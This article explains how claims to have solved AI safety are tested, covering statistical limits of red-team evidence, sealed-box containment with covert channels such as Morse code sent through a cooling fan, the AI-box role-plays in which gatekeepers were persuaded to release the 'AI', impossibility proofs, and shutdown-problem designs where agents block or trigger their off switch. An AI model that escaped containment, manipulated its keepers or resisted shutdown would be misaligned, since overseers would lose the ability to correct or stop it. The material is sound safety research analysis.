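# Claims to have solved AI safety: how proposed containment designs and guarantees are tested before anyone endorses them

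## What a claim to have solved AI safety has to show

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers never intended. Most of the work is piecemeal. Researchers find a method that, for example, makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often or catches more of its errors, and they report how much it helped. Occasionally, though, a researcher, company or funder puts forward a safety proposal (a design or method for preventing such harm) and claims that it would make even very powerful AI safe. Such proposals have included a sealed computer, an agent that accepts shutdown, a mathematical guarantee and, in a 2026 announcement by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a predictor without goals.

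People who discuss these claims often mean different things by "solved". *No, alignment isn't solved*, a news article in Transformer, collected several views early in 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit an AI safety job because he believed current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the problem solvable but not solved, since researchers were still working "on easy mode", with models that were not yet really superhuman. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Garriga-Alonso was predicting whether current methods will work, Dalrymple was estimating the remaining danger, which is still high for extinction even at 5%,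 and Leike was describing the systems on which the methods had been tried.

### Aligning an AI and containing it

Aligning an AI means giving it acceptable aims, while containing it means limiting what it can affect, whatever its aims are. A bank does both with its staff when it checks their references and prevents any clerk from opening the vault alone. Either can fail without the other. Training may leave an AI with aims that its developers did not intend, and a containment scheme may have a gap. Evidence that an AI behaves well is therefore poor evidence that its containment would hold, and little can be inferred about an AI's aims from the fact that its containment is sound.

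In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one of the more careful definitions of success. It concerns superintelligent AI, which is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task, and it starts from two goals. "Safety" means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. "Benefits" means having access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved if people achieve both goals, have built superintelligent AI agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial capabilities.

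Carlsmith describes lesser successes as "avoiding" the problem, which means never building such agents, or "handling" it, which means building them but being able to use them safely only for a few tasks, such as mathematics, or only in very restrictive environments. A box that held a superintelligence securely and let out only answers to mathematical questions would count as handling. Such a box might be well worth having, but calling it a solution would be an overstatement.

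In other ways the definition requires less than the word "solve" suggests. It does not require that the same methods work for still more capable AI, that a careful developer can keep pace with a reckless one, or that the danger is permanently removed. Someone could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense while another developer's AI was already loose and too strong to stop. Carlsmith also does not require an AI to fully share the values that humans would endorse after ideal reflection. Some people do require this because they think nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence with long-term goals, so any error in the goals would ruin the future. Carlsmith assumes neither point and expects that limiting an AI's options will help. This disagreement affects what evidence people will accept. Someone who thinks containment is hopeless in principle will want evidence about an AI's aims, however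 much evidence there is about its container.

### The five parts of a claim

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that answers a firm's email, and the company claims the agent "cannot leak customer records". Before anyone can test this claim, it needs to be more specific in five ways.

| Part | What it states | The email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The failures and adversaries that the proposal should withstand | Errors by the agent, and strangers who hide instructions in emails; dishonest staff are left out |
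| Property promised | What will not happen, or how rarely it will | No email carries a customer's record to an address outside the firm |
| Assumptions | Conditions that the argument needs and does not itself prove | Every outgoing email passes through a filter; the filter recognises every record |
| Argument or evidence | Reasons to believe in the property, given the assumptions | A proof about the filter's code, or a run of tests |
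| Scope | The systems, settings and period that the claim covers | This version of the agent, on email only, for a year |

A guarantee is a claim that the stated harm cannot happen, or is rarer than a stated bound, provided that the assumptions hold. A specification is a precise statement of what counts as safe behaviour. The specification in the table is too narrow, because an agent that leaked the customers' data by copying records into a shared online calendar would still satisfy it.

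Threat models for AI are hard to make complete. Engineers who build a chemical plant try to list every hazard before it opens, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats such a list as infeasible for AI, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only once they test a system in something like real use. The scope of a safety claim can also become outdated as models improve. Leike's "not yet really superhuman" described the models of early 2026, and by November an AI-written proof had settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers.

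Setting out the parts of a claim also shows what would refute it. A counterexample is a concrete situation in which a proposal's assumptions hold and it still fails. If a customer's record gets out because somebody switched off the filter, that isn't a counterexample, because the guarantee assumed a working filter, but it may still be a good reason not to buy the product. If the proposer hasn't written the assumptions down, they can answer each failure by adding another assumption, and the argument may never be settled.

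### Kinds of support

People often support claims to have solved AI safety with informal arguments, test results, statistical bounds or proofs. Each of these can rule out more than the one before it if its assumptions hold, but it is not necessarily more trustworthy. A good test of the real system can be worth more than a proof about a poor model of it.

An informal argument explains in words why a design should be safe. It takes little effort and can reveal a whole class of failures before anyone builds anything, but it does not justify any step that its author did not think to write down.

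Test results come from running the system and counting failures. A reproducible failure shows that the system can fail, but how much a clean record shows depends on how likely the testers were to find a failure if one existed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies this for red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Suppose a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, that is as strong a sign of safety as a clean run of about 4,400 fixed test prompts, where unsafe models misbehave on one prompt in 1,000 and safe ones half as often. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of safe models too, its failure is no evidence either way. Kaur therefore wants testers to try their methods first on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and notes that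 laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often the tests catch them. The same reasoning favours adaptive evaluation, in which the attackers know how the defence works.

A test run with no failures can put a statistical upper bound on a system's failure rate. If the system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this is 5% when p is about 0.003. A failure rate above 0.3% would therefore produce a clean run of 1,000 less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. In general, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". Drug regulators rely on it for side effects that no trial participant suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

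If a system passes 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a million uses a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

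Those trials would also have to be independent. Test prompts seldom are, because people tend to write many variants of a few templates. Kaur gives the standard correction. If prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the bound loosens to roughly 1%. By the same reasoning, an expert who tries a hundred attacks, each building on the last, has run one trial.

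The gap is largest when the cases in use differ from the cases in the test. The 0.3% applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and an adversary does not draw cases at random. If one input in 10,000 makes the system fail, a test of 1,000 inputs will very likely find no failures, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time, which makes the failure rate under attack 100%. Kaur shows that, without a further assumption linking the test to use, a clean test puts no upper limit on failures in use.

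*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) analyzes such a case, in which a gate scores each action an AI agent proposes and blocks the risky ones. On ordinary data, engineers can set the gate's threshold so that expected harm over a run stays below a chosen level δ. Once an adversary can alter the inputs, that bound no longer holds, and the new bound is δ plus a penalty for every step the agent takes. The paper also shows that if the adversary can give harmful actions any score that acceptable actions receive, the only gate of this type that never lets a harmful action through is one that blocks everything.

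A proof can rule out failures that no test would trigger. Formal verification means a machine-checked proof that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. It leaves open whether the specification is right, whether the model matches the real system, and whether the trusted base is correct. The trusted base is the parts the proof relies on but does not cover, including the program that checks the proof. In the proof language Lean, this program is a small component called the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bugs in the kernel and rival checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers (there are now 36) and by writing checkers with their own correctness proofs.

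### Valid arguments and true assumptions

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Checking whether those assumptions are true is a separate task that usually requires people with different skills.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how far validity checking has come. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), outsiders certified it in about a day, using four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which comes from Mathlib, a shared library that predates the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different authors in different programming languages,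 accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms, so the list of assumptions is short and public. These checks were necessary because "checked in Lean" means little on its own when an AI has written the code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had explained eight days earlier.

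Mathematical claims are easier to check, though, because a result like the Riemann hypothesis doesn't depend on facts about the world. A proof about an AI system rests on assumptions about hardware, users, and perhaps what the AI can work out, and a proof checker can't test whether those assumptions are true. Wrong assumptions can be deadly even when the theory is well understood, as in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

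The example comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who worked out what the possibility of such mistakes does to a very small risk estimate. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report can give only the probability of X if A is true. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

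Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the developer's argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10%. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 0.000001 to the total risk, or just under one in a million. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.10, or one in a thousand. The total is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

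A lower estimate therefore adds almost no assurance. If the developer lowered the estimate to one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a thousand. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The same problem applies to that figure. It helps more to make a flaw less likely or less harmful, for instance by adding a second safeguard that does not share the first one's assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise a later analysis of the collider for a similar approach, in which it offers three arguments in sequence, each of which still stands if the one before it fails.

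There is some evidence about the first figure, the 1% chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The 10% figure for the risk given a flaw has much weaker support, and they concede that this term is the hardest to estimate. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason to think the system safe, but it doesn't make the system dangerous. Someone who expects powerful AI to be harmless by default will put this risk far below 10%, while someone who expects the opposite will put it higher. Many disputes about safety proposals are probably disagreements about this number, even when the parties are arguing about the design.

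A common objection is that the same reasoning would count against dropping a pencil, since one could also be wrong about whether that is safe. *Probing the Improbable* replies that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel. This reply does not work for an AI system that its own developers consider dangerous without safeguards.

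### Who does the checking

People often confuse four kinds of scrutiny that can lower the chance of an undetected flaw: peer review, published critique, replication and independent verification. In peer review, other specialists assess a written work, usually for a journal or a funder. They judge its reasoning and seldom rerun anything. Published critique can come from anyone, at any time, and may catch something that the whole original group missed. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had been running for five years under a flawed safety report when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny. Critique can also challenge the type of evidence used. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability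 Safety Case* (2026) objected that the company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, relied almost wholly on behavioural tests and gave no reason why such tests should suffice. Replication means repeating the work to see whether the same result comes out, which catches slips and flukes but carries over any bad assumption. In independent verification, people outside the claimant's control examine the evidence themselves, as the Lean community did with Alpöge's code. This demands the most of the claimant, who has to hand over the evidence, and for an AI company that may include the model itself. Kaur argues that outside evaluators are most useful for judging whether a test was large enough, and close enough to real use, to support the company's claim.

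## Sealed boxes for a superintelligent AI, and the impossibility proofs against them

The oldest proposal for making a superintelligent AI safe is to shut it in a computer whose only connection to the outside world is a channel through which people ask questions and read the answers. Researchers call this boxing, and they call an AI that only answers questions an oracle. Boxing is appealing because people could ask the AI for a cancer drug without having to know its goals. Some critics reply that the people reading the answers are the weak point. Others say they have a mathematical proof that containment is impossible. That claim is as sweeping as a claim to have solved AI safety, so the proof's assumptions and scope need the same checks.

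### Channels out of the box

In 1973, long before anyone applied confinement to superintelligence, Butler Lampson asked how someone could run an untrusted program without letting it pass data to anyone but its caller. He distinguished legitimate channels, which the designers provide, such as a text terminal, from covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies this analysis to AI in *The AI containment problem*, giving the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and could use it to send Morse code. Lampson thought designers would have to list every channel and block each one, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. The designers of a sealed box therefore have to assume that their list is complete, which they cannot easily check.

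*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) proposed a stricter protocol that, among other measures, allowed the AI only yes-or-no answers. A thousand such answers carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, which leaves an AI little room to argue. But it can still lie, and a false "yes" when asked whether a drug is safe takes only one bit. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol "might delay" the harm from superintelligence.

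In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom similarly concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that acts freely, but would still be dangerous. An oracle with its own goals can choose answers that increase its influence over whoever reads them. Armstrong later worked on a design that removes this incentive. A machine hides a small, random share of the oracle's answers from everyone and later compares them with what happened. The oracle is scored only on these hidden answers, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. The design assumes that the hidden answers stay hidden and that the AI cares only about its score on the current question. Bengio's Scientist AI, a predictor without goals, descends from these oracle proposals.

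Tighter boxes also make an AI less useful. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes an extreme case in which the computers are buried under a dozen metres of concrete and an AI would be "safe, but useless". The page's short answer to the question in its title is that developers won't use a box.

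Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed using the box only for testing. Developers want to test an AI before they release it, but if the AI is capable enough, the test itself may be dangerous. The paper, which followed a survey of the problem a year earlier, gives guidelines for software that lets researchers study an AI while limiting information leaks, cyberattacks from inside and attempts to manipulate staff. The container has to hold only for the length of a test, which is much easier to achieve than permanent confinement. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments meant to isolate them.

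### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued that no box would contain such an AI because it would talk its keepers into letting it out. People replied that they could just say no. In 2002 he offered to play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, against a "gatekeeper" who had sole power to let the AI out. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if the AI stayed in. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

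After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a protocol. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper chooses it voluntarily and isn't tricked into it. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up but may resist in any way, including by dropping out of character. Neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought readers of a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them.

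He has a point, since a transcript shows only what one player tried on one person. But without transcripts, outsiders can't confirm that the players followed the rules or tell why the gatekeepers gave in. The gatekeepers may have had a weakness that most people share, or they may have released a pretend AI for reasons that wouldn't persuade them to release a real one. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Yampolskiy agrees that confinement is unlikely to last, but he dismissed the games as unscientific and designed to show that confinement fails.

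The sample is also small. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Even that range assumes the gatekeepers were chosen at random, but Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine losing.

Other people have repeated the game, with mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two wins by Tuxedage, one in 2013 as the AI against the gatekeeper SoundLogic and one as a gatekeeper. A third person read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that it followed the rules, which is a small step towards independent verification, but Tuxedage declined to publish the log. SoundLogic said afterwards that letting the AI out had been the wrong decision. Tuxedage called wins for the AI "the exception rather than the norm" and lost the next two games.

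If the players were honest, a single win refutes a gatekeeper who said that no words could change their mind. A human played the AI, so the losses show little about superintelligence. The rules put one person in charge, barred them from consulting anyone, and let the AI player invent the result of any test the gatekeeper asked for. A real developer could require several people to agree and could run real tests, so the wins show little about a well-designed box either. In one respect the rules made the AI's task harder than it would be in reality, because getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape didn't count as a win. The role-plays are a good reason to doubt that a gatekeeper will hold firm, but they can't show how often one would fail.

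### The halting-problem argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a seemingly much stronger argument, a theorem that no perfect harm-checker can exist. Such a checker, Harm(R, D), would take any program R and any input D, always finish, and correctly report whether running R on D would harm humans.

The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will halt, meaning eventually stop. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the first to predict whether the second will halt, and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was "halts" and halt if it was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

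Alfonseca and colleagues then build a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I and has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The second step begins only if the first one ends. The proof treats running T as an isolated calculation that harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. A perfect harm-checker applied to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts on I. Since this would work for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

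For example, T could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and halt if it finds one. The checker would then have to settle the Riemann hypothesis to decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous. With other choices of T, it would have to settle a vast number of other mathematical questions, and no single procedure can answer all of them.

So far the theorem concerns programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, that its input can include any program and data, and that it can harm people. Deciding whether such a machine will do harm is then as hard as deciding it for programs in general, and the paper concludes that containment is "incomputable".

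Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues narrowed their claim before publication. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the early version from 2016, called "such containment" impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract says "total containment", and a new passage grants that people might still check for harm with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. The title stayed the same, and the publicity was just as broad. The Max Planck Society's research summary was headlined *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which the theorem does not establish.

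### What the theorem leaves open

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group in Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The paper accepts the mathematics, most of which it traces to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, but disputes the conclusion. The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for every program. Engineers need to check only the program they intend to run, and they can write it to be easy to check. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

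Until Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, nobody could have said whether the version of HaltHarm that searches for a counterexample to it was harmless. The proof, which outsiders certified, shows that it is, because the search never ends. People were able to settle this case even though Turing's theorem still holds.

The paper's definition of containment is also very demanding. A control strategy has to block the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A cautious checker, which blocks every program it can't prove safe, would fail this definition because it would also block some harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't rule out building one. Such a checker may block so much that the AI is of little use, depending on which programs people want to run.

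More basically, the theorem is about predicting what a program will do, whereas a box limits what the program can affect. A dozen metres of concrete around an AI's computers would contain it even if nobody could predict its next calculation. The proof relies on such containment when it assumes that the program T cannot do harm while it runs in isolation.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of the reply. They say that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a language able to express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel written in C, which can express any program, so the language is not an obstacle. The state of the world is a more serious obstacle, because proving that an AI's answers will never harm anyone would require an accurate model of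 how people respond to them. Proving that the AI can't open a network connection requires much less, and developers of verified containment software aim for properties of this kind.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" also argues that checking would be hard in practice. It compares the task with finding "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. Among programs with only five internal states, the record-holder took 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state program with a computer-checked proof. This took decades for programs far simpler than any AI, which supports the paper's claim that checking is hard. That it was possible at all supports CSER's point that undecidable problems can have solvable cases. The paper itself notes that undecidability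 means only that the checking has to become more complex without limit as the programs grow.

CSER's reply is less convincing about the AI that companies build. CSER suggests that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, but today's agents spend much of their time writing and running new code. Engineers also don't write a neural network's behaviour line by line in a form that is easy to check. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk. The serious doubts about checking a superintelligence are therefore practical, and the halting problem adds little to them.

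### A proof from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because they have no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

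Hasan encodes a single AI interaction as a string x, made up of the input, the AI's output and the policy that the output should obey. P(x) means that the output obeys the policy. The verifier is a formal theory T, a system of axioms and rules that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. The theorem says that, once n is large enough, T cannot prove any statement of the form

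P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose T could prove such a statement for n equal to one million. Then a short program could search T's proofs for one of this form and print the x it is about. The program needs the rules of T, a search routine and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write down. If the rules and the routine take 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. Yet it prints x, which T proves no program of a million bits or fewer can print. T proves only true statements, so this is a contradiction. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of n, so the same contradiction appears for every large enough n.

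The theorem is correct, but its proof doesn't depend on the policy. Deleting P(x) leaves a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, that a formal theory can't prove any string to be more complex than a certain limit. T can't prove that the interaction is complex, but it may easily prove that the interaction obeys the policy.

Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This does not follow. If a policy requires only that the output begin with a 1, a verifier can certify every compliant interaction by checking the first bit, even if the rest of the output is a million coin tosses. For some other policies, such as one requiring the AI to output only programs that never halt, no verifier can certify every compliant interaction. But Turing's argument already shows this, and the complexity of the output is not the reason.

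Hasan's paper proposes that an AI attach a proof of compliance to each output, for a verifier to check. If complexity prevented a theory from proving compliance, the AI would have no proof in that theory to attach. Attaching proofs may still be a good idea, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but the theorem gives no particular reason to do it.

### Yampolskiy's wider argument

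In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled" by any method, boxes included. He makes the same case in a journal article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). This is consistent with his work on containment, which he presented as a way to buy time.

Yampolskiy's argument rests partly on the burden of proof. He says computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and nobody has shown that controlling a superintelligence is possible even in principle. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes control will succeed, but the lack of a proof that it is possible does not show that it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility and "I can't see any way to do that", and tries to provide the proof.

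Yampolskiy focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. He reasons that if people could control the worst case, they could also control the easier ones. But a proof that the worst case cannot be controlled would not show how capable an AI could become before control failed. Yampolskiy answers that technical progress will eventually force people to face the worst case. That is a forecast about what people will build, and they could choose not to build it.

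The standard of success matters as much as the mathematics. Yampolskiy says the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", never "100% Safe AI", and that where human extinction is at stake there is "no such thing as partial safety". By this standard, the small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues allow would count as failure. But most people would see a great difference between a 10% risk of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million risk, and would give up a lot to get the lower one.

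Yampolskiy's standard is more reasonable if the risk recurs. A one-in-a-million chance of losing control each day adds up to a 50% chance over about 1,900 years. With a thousand such systems running independently, it takes less than two years. Both figures depend on the daily risk staying constant, and none of these theorems proves that people couldn't keep reducing it.

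## Designs for an AI that would accept being switched off

A box limits what an AI can affect. Another way to keep control is to build an AI that has no reason to resist the people in charge. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets those people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. Every computer has a power switch, but a capable enough agent may treat the switch as an obstacle to its task. A machine told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so if it plans well, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct to survive.

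### Making the machine indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosives, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tested a version of this idea mathematically. Their agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. One function, U_N, scores its normal job. Another, U_S, scores how well it shuts down. They wanted to combine the two so that the agent would meet five criteria:

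1. It shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If the job is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Utility indifference adds a correction, f, that makes the two cases equal:

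U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here a is the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and E means the expected value. An agent that shuts down receives the score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. If the job is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3, the correction is 7.

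Soares and colleagues proved that an agent built to their design shuts down when its shutdown button is pressed, and that it won't give up any of its normal score to change the chance of the button being pressed. They also reported two ways the design fails.

One problem concerns the fourth criterion. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will make no effort to ensure that the machinery stops when someone presses the button. If the machinery would keep running, the value of a shutdown might fall from 3 to −100, but the correction would rise from 7 to 110, so the agent's total would still be 10.

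In the other failure, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, so the agent builds it, which violates the third criterion. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to doing something destructive whenever its plans went badly, so that people would shut it down.

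Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but the problem with the machinery seemed central to the technique. They described the shutdown problem as "wide-open". Their criticism of their own design was still useful because it gave later researchers a list of criteria to meet and two counterexamples that anyone can check by hand.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third criterion from that list, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. Researchers also disagree about how hard the problem is. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, described a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced agents and proved that it works in "a large set of non-hostile universes", but acknowledged that something in a hostile universe might be strong enough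 to break it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that an agent which meets a few innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with its shutdown button, either by keeping people from pressing it or by getting it pressed, even at a cost to itself.

Soares and colleagues also rejected two approaches that other researchers later developed. One made the agent uncertain about its goals, and the other penalised it for deception and for blocking the button.

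### Making the machine uncertain

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their machine aims at whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. If the human reaches for the switch, the machine treats this as evidence that its plan was bad. The machine can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human either allow it or switch the machine off.

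Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for the human to decide and the human never errs, the human allows a good plan and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

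People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting without asking, so the machine no longer has a reason to defer. A machine that is more confident in its plan stops deferring sooner:

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Human error rate at which the reason to wait is gone |
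|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10e | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the machine defers only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off using a model in which people err less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any machine belief and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both were "typically not realistic".

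Sometimes a machine ought to overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But in their design, the machine judges who is competent to use the switch. Developers can't get around this by making the machine very unsure of everything, since that would make it of little use. In their simulations, this loss of usefulness was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

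### A machine that is confident and wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers make a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the Off-Switch Game, in which a machine learns what a person values from what they do. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the machine's formula for human values has a plus sign where it should have a minus. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The faulty formula turns the −50 into +54, so a faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human says. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Because they can never win more than 2, they lose on average however well they give instructions.

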